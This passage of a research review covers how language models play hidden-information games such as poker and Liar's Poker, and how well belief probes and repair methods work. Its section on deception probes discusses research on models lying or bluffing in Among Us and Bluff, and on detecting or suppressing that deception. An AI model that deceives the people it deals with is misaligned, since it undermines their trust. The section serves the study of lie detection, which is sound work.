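Sobotka and colleagues reply that they don't assume the model uses the decoded belief. They define a belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear formula can read from the activations when the model decides. The next parts of the model also begin by applying linear formulas to the activations, so they could use the same information. If the model acts on something less accurate, the study is meant to measure that gap, whatever its cause.

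To check whether the probe was doing the inference itself, they also trained a linear formula on the raw facts of the game (past moves, payoffs and round numbers). This formula estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, but those are easy to read off as the share of A moves. It did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did clearly better. The model's layers had therefore transformed the facts into a form more useful to a linear probe. The model may not have learned to infer these things, though, because a network with random weights also mixes its inputs in ways that can help a linear probe. Running the same probe on an untrained network would test this.

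Their other main reply is that the payoff comparison involves no steering and shows that the activations contain enough information to play much better, whether or not the probe has found the belief that drives the model's moves. This answers the doubt about steering well, but the comparison uses the opponent's probabilities, the one target that the raw facts predict almost as well as the probe does. A player who counted the opponent's past moves would probably do nearly as well as one who used the probe. The comparison therefore shows that the models make poor use of the history they are given, and is weaker evidence that they form a good belief and then neglect it.

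In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's next move became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. This order is consistent with the model inferring the type before choosing a move. The type could still be decoded in the later layers, so the information was still present when the model chose. These results are correlational and don't show that the choice depended on the inferred type.

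### Commercial models and reasoning

The researchers had no access to the activations of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they could test only the models' stated beliefs and moves. Of the three, only GPT-5.4 mini answered without first reasoning in writing.

The two reasoning models gave more accurate beliefs than the other models in almost every task. They identified the opponent's type more often with two steps than with one, perhaps because the second pair of probabilities gave them more evidence. Their updates still drifted away from Bayes' rule in long games, but more slowly than the others' did. They also showed little bias toward particular letters, whereas GPT-5.4 mini was biased toward B.

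The researchers compared payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini. In matrix games with two moves, the best response to its stated belief would have earned more than its own play in 8.5% of games. With three moves, the share rose to 28.1%. So the large gap in the open-weight models is not typical of newer models in the simplest games, though it can return when the game becomes slightly harder. None of these models is as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

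### Probes for deception

Other probes are meant to detect when a player is deceiving the others. Researchers usually evaluate them by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, trained a linear probe on contrasting examples from outside the game and tested it on Phi-4, a small 2024 model, as it played. The probe scored 0.984 on what players said in meetings, excluding their private reasoning, and 0.653 on all actions, most of which were not speech.

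The high score is hard to interpret because the deception label largely coincided with the impostor role, as the paper notes. Crewmates almost never lied, so a probe that detected only the speaker's role would also have scored well. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also found two internal features that helped identify impostors. Steering another model, Llama 3.3 70B, with the best features did not make its impostors more honest. They behaved as before or, with stronger steering, began to hallucinate.

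A better test would compare true and false statements made in the same role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) did this outside games, placing true and false answers after the same instruction to play a character, such as a flat-earther. Many of the eight existing probes it tested failed, and further tests showed that the probes often tracked something else, such as whether an answer followed instructions or was likely in its context. In a hidden-role game, an impostor's lie may differ from a crewmate's honest remark in both of these ways. *Telling FIBS* labels its training examples, some of them from deception games, by whether the model says something it believes to be false, and uses equal numbers of each label.

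*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) is the best-controlled study of bluffing. In its card game, Bluff, a player puts cards face down and announces their rank, truthfully or not. The prompt contains no instruction to deceive. The researchers ran four small reasoning models repeatedly from the same position and kept one honest and one deceptive attempt. The two attempts therefore had the same role, cards and instructions, and differed only in the model's reasoning and claim. The researchers did the same in four other settings, including car sales and negotiation over a job offer.

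To find where a model settled on deception, researchers cut off its written reasoning after a given sentence and had the model complete it 50 times. If 20% of the completions were deceptive before a sentence and 70% after it, that sentence had moved the model toward deceiving. Jumps of more than 30 percentage points occurred in 16% of the deceptive attempts by gpt-oss 20B and 58% of those by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, the first such jump came a little past the middle of the reasoning.

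The researchers then tried to predict these jumps in a setting left out of the training data. Predictors based on the words scored between 0.47 and 0.54, roughly chance. Those based on activations scored between 0.65 and 0.71, and adding information about which earlier words the model was attending to raised the best score to 0.76. Some signal of approaching deception therefore carried over between settings, but it is much too weak for a reliable lie detector.

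Finally, Merrill and Srivastava used Bluff to select a small share of each model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and replaced their activations with those from an honest continuation. In the other four settings, this reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads usually reduced it by less than 15%.

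Making one sentence less likely doesn't stop a model from deceiving with different wording. When the researchers steered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for the first 50 tokens after the cut, then let it finish without steering, the share of deceptive outcomes fell only from 63.0% to 51.9%. The labels also don't establish that the model intended to deceive.

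## Experiments that try to repair the play

Another way to find out why a model plays badly is to supply something it may lack and see whether its play improves. Suppose a model in the second seat of Kuhn poker never bluffs with the jack. If it starts bluffing at about the right rate once software tells it which card it holds, it was probably misreading the card. If it does so only when given a random number generator, it had trouble randomizing. But if it bluffs correctly only when the prompt tells it to bet a third of its jacks, we learn little about the cause, because giving it the answer would help no matter what was wrong.

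Most real repairs supply several things at once, so it is often unclear which of them mattered.

### Prompting a model to think about its opponent

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Suspicion-Agent*, tried to improve GPT-4's play in Leduc poker with prompts alone. They compared three versions of an agent:

- With plain planning, the agent reviewed earlier hands, proposed several plans and estimated how likely each was to win.
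- With first-order modeling, it also described the opponent's habits, estimated the probability of each card the opponent might hold, and predicted the response to each plan.
- With second-order modeling, it also considered what the opponent would infer about its own cards and habits.

Against DMC, a program that had learned by self-play, the agent lost 72 chips over 100 hands with plain planning, lost 26 with first-order modeling and won 24 with second-order modeling. Against a CFR+ program, it lost 89 chips with plain planning and 22 with second-order modeling.

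By the earlier estimate for Leduc, luck can shift a 100-hand total by about 60 chips, so it can shift the difference between two such totals by about 85. The 96-chip improvement against DMC is slightly larger than that, and the 67-chip improvement against CFR+ is smaller.

The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The agent checked and called most with plain planning, and raised most with second-order modeling. Guo and colleagues credit the agent's understanding of other players' thinking, but a prompt that encouraged more raising might have worked as well. They don't report how accurately the agent judged its opponent's beliefs.

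The agent's largest win, 142 chips, came against a learning program that always called. The agent raised less against it than against CFR+, which makes sense because bluffs can't succeed against a player who never folds. The prompts also depended on a capable model, since GPT-3.5 using the same prompts lost an average of 55 chips per match.

### The knowing–doing gap

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 in Leduc poker and limit Texas hold'em. All eight lost to the CFR-based program in both games, though GPT-4o and o4-mini lost only eight chips each in 100 hands of Leduc. That is no worse than Suspicion-Agent's result, and neither model used Suspicion-Agent's elaborate prompts.

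From the models' written reasoning, Dai and colleagues identified three flaws:

- The models relied on rules of thumb instead of game theory.
- They got facts wrong. GPT-4o called a king and a ten a weak hand and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning.
- They did not always do what their reasoning recommended. Qwen2.5-3B concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised.

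The paper calls the last flaw the *knowing–doing gap*. It is distinct from the belief–action gap, which is the difference between a player's move and the best response to its belief. If a model believes its opponent is probably bluffing but still argues that it should fold, and then folds, it has a belief–action gap but no knowing–doing gap.

GPT-4.1-mini graded 20 reasoning samples from each of five models. It scored each flaw from 0 to 2, where 2 means no flaw. The knowing–doing gap was the smallest of the three flaws for every model in both games. In Leduc, o4-mini scored 1.85 for acting on its reasoning and 1.56 for getting the facts right.

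### Training on a solver's judgments

Dai and colleagues then tried to fix these flaws by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, in two stages. They first trained it to imitate about 5,000 examples that paired a CFR+ solver's move with an explanation written by a language model. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a solver scored each move by its regret, so feedback did not have to wait for the result of the hand.

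Another version used only the second stage, and another replaced that stage with self-play, where the only reward was the outcome of the game. The last version, ToolPoker, could call a solver during play. The table gives the chips won or lost in 100 hands of Leduc against CFR+, and the grades for reasoning in that game.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Chips against CFR+ | Uses game theory | Facts | Acts on its reasoning |
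|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −68.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Solver-scored practice only | −55.0 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.64 |
| Imitation, then self-play | −103.5 | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| Imitation, then solver-scored practice | −34.0 | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| ToolPoker | −3.0 | Nearly 2 | Nearly 2 | Nearly 2 |

By this measure, the two-stage training nearly eliminated the model's reliance on rules of thumb. It also made the model act on its reasoning about as consistently as o4-mini. The model still made many factual errors and lost. Closing most of the knowing–doing gap was not enough for good play, because a model that acts on mistaken reasoning will still choose bad moves.

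The version trained by self-play sounded much more like an expert than the original but lost more chips. The grades for reasoning may also be too high, because Dai and colleagues used the same three measures to select the training examples. A model trained on text that scores well will tend to produce more of it, whether or not its reasoning improves.

### Letting the model call a solver

When ToolPoker calls its solver, it receives a recommended move, its chance of winning and an estimate of the hands the opponent might hold. Training rewarded it for calling the tool properly and for matching the solver's move. In limit hold'em, it won about 60 chips from each of three learning programs and lost five to a program based on CFR. The original model had lost between 53.5 and 188 chips to each of these four programs.

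Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining losses, three and five chips in 100 hands, to occasional errors in calling the solver. But a model that copies a solver's moves should roughly break even against a similar solver, and luck could easily produce losses this small.

ToolPoker shows that a small model can learn to use a solver and explain the solver's advice. The solver gives the model a move along with its chance of winning and the opponent's likely hands, so the results don't show which of these the model had been missing. Providing only the last two would test whether the model can use them to choose a good move.

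Both stages of training were necessary. Without the imitation stage, the model could call the solver but played and explained its moves less well. With imitation alone, its explanations followed the expert style but it played poorly.

### PokerSkill: expert rules around a language model

*PokerSkill* (May 2026) replaces the solver during play with ordinary code that reads the cards and the betting, labels the situation, and adds the relevant expert advice to the prompt. This is partly meant to prevent misreadings, such as when Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but wrote that it had a king, a queen and no pair.

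The code also limits what the model may do. Each type of hand has an "attack budget", and larger bets use up more of it. In an ordinary pot, a pair made with the highest shared card and backed by the best possible side card starts with a budget of 3. A half-pot bet uses roughly 0.85 and a pot-sized bet roughly 1.25, so about 0.9 remains after one of each. If the budget calls for a check, the model must check, except in a few cases such as a bluff on the river with a worthless hand.

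These are the losses to GTO Wizard AI in big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100), with the published margins. The paper uses thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), and 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 ± 2.5 | 5.7 ± 2.1 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 ± 4.4 | 8.0 ± 2.9 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 ± 2.8 | 8.7 ± 6.4 | 49% |
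| PokerSkill's rules without a language model | – | 13.2 ± 1.9 | – |

The paper describes the margins as standard errors in one place and as 95% intervals in another. If they are standard errors, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are probably real, but the one for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

The last row comes from the paper's only ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. Without a language model, the rules lost as much as GPT-5.5 did with an ordinary prompt. Combining the two cut the loss by more than half, which suggests that GPT-5.5 added something the rules lacked. For the two Claude models, the advantage over the rules alone is within the margin of error.

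Even for GPT-5.5, this comparison may exaggerate the model's contribution. When the rules allowed several moves, the version without a language model always took the first one on the list. A slightly better method, such as picking at random, might have narrowed the difference.

### Where PokerSkill's strategy comes from

Much of the program's strategy comes from solvers, through human experts. Experienced players who had studied solvers for years wrote its rules. They supplied tables of how often to play each starting hand in 12 situations, and advice for about 60 betting sequences and 23 types of hand. The paper calls the method "training-free" and "solver-free", which is true of the program during play.

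One published hand shows how little GPT-5.5 sometimes had to decide. It held the five and four of clubs and re-raised before the flop, citing the table of starting hands. On the flop, the code listed a single option, a bet of a quarter of the pot, and GPT-5.5 bet close to that amount. On the turn, the code listed only a check, and it checked. On the river, its hand was worthless, and it bluffed with a bet of three quarters of the pot.

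The effect of the rules also can't be separated from the effect of reading the cards better. Labeling the cards correctly without giving strategic advice would show how much of the loss comes from misreading, but the paper does not include this test. A rough calculation suggests that misreading is not the whole problem. GPT-5.3 confused suits in about 2% of hands. If GPT-5.5 did so equally often, each mistake would have to lose nearly four big blinds on average to explain its improvement of 7.5 bb/100.

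Some errors persisted even with the rules. The model often chose a poor bet size when the rules allowed it to bet. The rules gave unsuitable advice for hands on the border between two types. The model also made bets that were reasonable individually but together left it in a difficult position on the river, because the rules included no plan for the whole hand and the model didn't make one. These observations come from reading hands with large losses, so they don't show how common each error was.

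### The comparison with Slumbot

PokerSkill's abstract emphasizes that its agents outperform Slumbot, an older program that lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI. By this measure, however, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were already ahead of Slumbot with an ordinary prompt, and so were the rules without a language model. Of the three models tested with PokerSkill, only Claude Opus 4.6 overtook Slumbot, and it had originally trailed by an amount well within the margin of error.

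The comparison is also indirect, since Slumbot and the language models never played each other. A player who loses less to one strong opponent can still lose a direct match. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, for example, finished in opposite orders on the GTO Wizard benchmark and in Game Arena. Comparing each model's play with and without PokerSkill gives much better evidence that PokerSkill helps.

GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the test can't show whether PokerSkill makes a model less predictable. Strict rules about which hands the model may bet could even make it easier to predict, particularly since the code is public.

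### A trained policy as advice in Liar's Poker

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) gave models probabilities for each move instead of rules. In its small version of Liar's Poker, two players each receive three digits between 1 and 3. They take turns making rising claims about all six digits, such as "three 2s", until someone challenges. The challenged player can let the claim stand or replace it once with a higher one, which is a good opportunity to bluff.

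Solly is a small neural network trained by self-play on billions of hands. Over 1,000 hands, it won 60% against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3. Both language models based their bids on the probability that a claim was true and generally played as if the opponent was not bluffing. GPT-4.1 never replaced a challenged bid.

The models' honest bidding also revealed their hands. When two copies of o3 played against Solly in a three-player game, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12, and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues think the winning copy benefited because the other copy's bids reliably showed what it held.

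The researchers then tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and showed them the probability Solly would assign to each possible move in their position. Most of the models did better with this advice, and most also reasoned less. GPT-5.4's average fell from 4,049 to 932 reasoning tokens per decision.

Some models finished ahead of Solly. Dewey and colleagues conclude that the models' own reasoning added something, because a player who only copied Solly should break even. But each new test lasted only 200 rounds, with one unit at stake in each, so luck can account for about 14 units per 100 rounds in either direction. Even a program trained specifically to exploit Solly won only 12 units per 100 rounds, an advantage too small to detect in 200 rounds.

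By contrast, when Sobotka and colleagues wrote a decoded belief into the prompt, models' moves changed but their payoffs didn't reliably rise. A model given a belief must still work out the best response, whereas Solly's probabilities already point to a move. The two studies used different models and games, but the difference in results fits the idea that some models have trouble turning a belief into a move.

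### Solvers in negotiation and debate

A solver can choose only from a fixed list of moves, which a conversation doesn't have. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) therefore had the solver choose an instruction for a language model, which then wrote the message. In negotiations over when to meet, the instruction named a day to propose. In a fruit-trading game it set a tone, such as assertive or submissive, and in a debate it set a style of argument. The players' preferences and stocks of fruit were hidden.

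The researchers used PaLM 2, a 2023 model, to write the messages and judge the payoffs. They ran the CFR solver on 200 generated games of each kind and compared following its instructions with letting the model choose. In debates, where a player scored 0 or 1, switching to the solver's instructions raised a player's average payoff by 0.106. When both players followed the solver, a player gained only 0.024 by deviating. The gains in the other two games were smaller but had a similar ratio.

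The solver's strategy is hard to exploit only within this simplified game. An opponent could say something that no listed instruction covers, or a human judge might score the conversation differently. The model writing the messages also has to follow the instruction it is given. In debates, another model could identify the intended style from the message in 75 of 100 cases. Gemp and colleagues used a method that adds new instructions as it runs, but these still cover only a small part of what people might say.

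### Letting the model describe the game and the solver play it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, divided the work differently in September 2026. Large card games have too many possible hands for a solver to treat each one separately, so programmers group similar hands together. Here a language model helps to form the groups:

1. It reads the rules and proposes features that matter, such as how close a hand is to the strongest possible one.
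2. It scores every hand on each feature from 0 to 1.
3. Ordinary software groups hands with similar scores.
4. CFR computes a strategy in which all the hands in a group play the same way.

In two Texas hold'em endgames, with 100 groups, the resulting strategies were up to 62% less exploitable than those from a standard method that groups hands by expected strength.

A model could have learned poker's important features from books, so Li and Huang also invented a game about racing vehicles. Each player has a hidden vehicle with a power, a grip and one terrain on which it travels 10 units farther. Two vehicles can travel the same distance on average but do best on different terrains, so a player should bet on them differently once the terrain is known. The model's groups of vehicles beat a simple ranking at every level of detail tested.

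This suggests that a strong model can recognize what matters in an unfamiliar game even if it couldn't calculate how often to bet. It doesn't show that the model can play the game, because the solver computes every move. In poker, the method also improved on the standard method only when it used a frontier model.

### Training by self-play

Self-play could in principle teach a model to play well without a solver or adviser during the game. Dai and colleagues found mixed results. In Kuhn poker, imitation followed by self-play took Qwen2.5-7B from an average loss of 28.8 chips per match to an average gain of 10.7. In Leduc, which has many more situations, the same method made its results worse against all seven opponents that had also played the original model. Practice scored by a solver worked better there, perhaps because it is hard to tell from the outcome of a hand which of several moves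 was wrong.

Practice can also reward habits that win without much skill, like the copied speeches of the Werewolf villagers described earlier.

Small networks that are not language models have had more success. *Alpha-Kitten* (November 2026) trained agents to play Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player loses by drawing a bomb without a card to defuse it. One agent learned to copy several trained players, then improved through self-play in a league. It beat two open-weight language models that received the same information in text form and chose from the same list of moves. Varying the teachers did not help. After self-play, agents that had copied six versions of one algorithm beat agents that had copied six different teachers.

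Skill gained through self-play may not carry over to other games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, lists transfer between games as an open question for self-play. It notes that AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself, started from scratch in each game. Solly's network works for only one size of Liar's Poker, because its inputs and outputs depend on the number of digits and players.

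Language models might transfer more of what they learn to a new game, since they can read its rules. Researchers could test this by training a model through self-play on some of the card games that Shadarevian and colleagues generated, then evaluating it on others. A control model should get the same amount of practice on a task without an opponent, because extra training might improve reasoning in general without teaching anything about hidden information.

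### Which failures yield to repair

Misreading cards is the easiest failure to correct, because ordinary code can identify a hand perfectly. Nobody has yet measured how much a strong model would gain from that correction alone.

Computation outside the model helps with exact quantities, such as the chance of winning and the frequency of each move, and with making the random draw. But the model has to use it, and in *Do Language Models Mix?* some models mostly ignored the random number generator when using it was optional.

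PokerSkill's agents still had trouble sizing their bets and planning a whole hand. Most of these tests used opponents that do not adapt, so they can't measure whether a repaired model would hide its habits from an observant player or notice when the other player changes strategy. In open conversation, no solver can list the possible moves, and prompting alone has not reliably helped. For example, asking Llama for more cryptic clues in The Chameleon barely changed its group's win rate.
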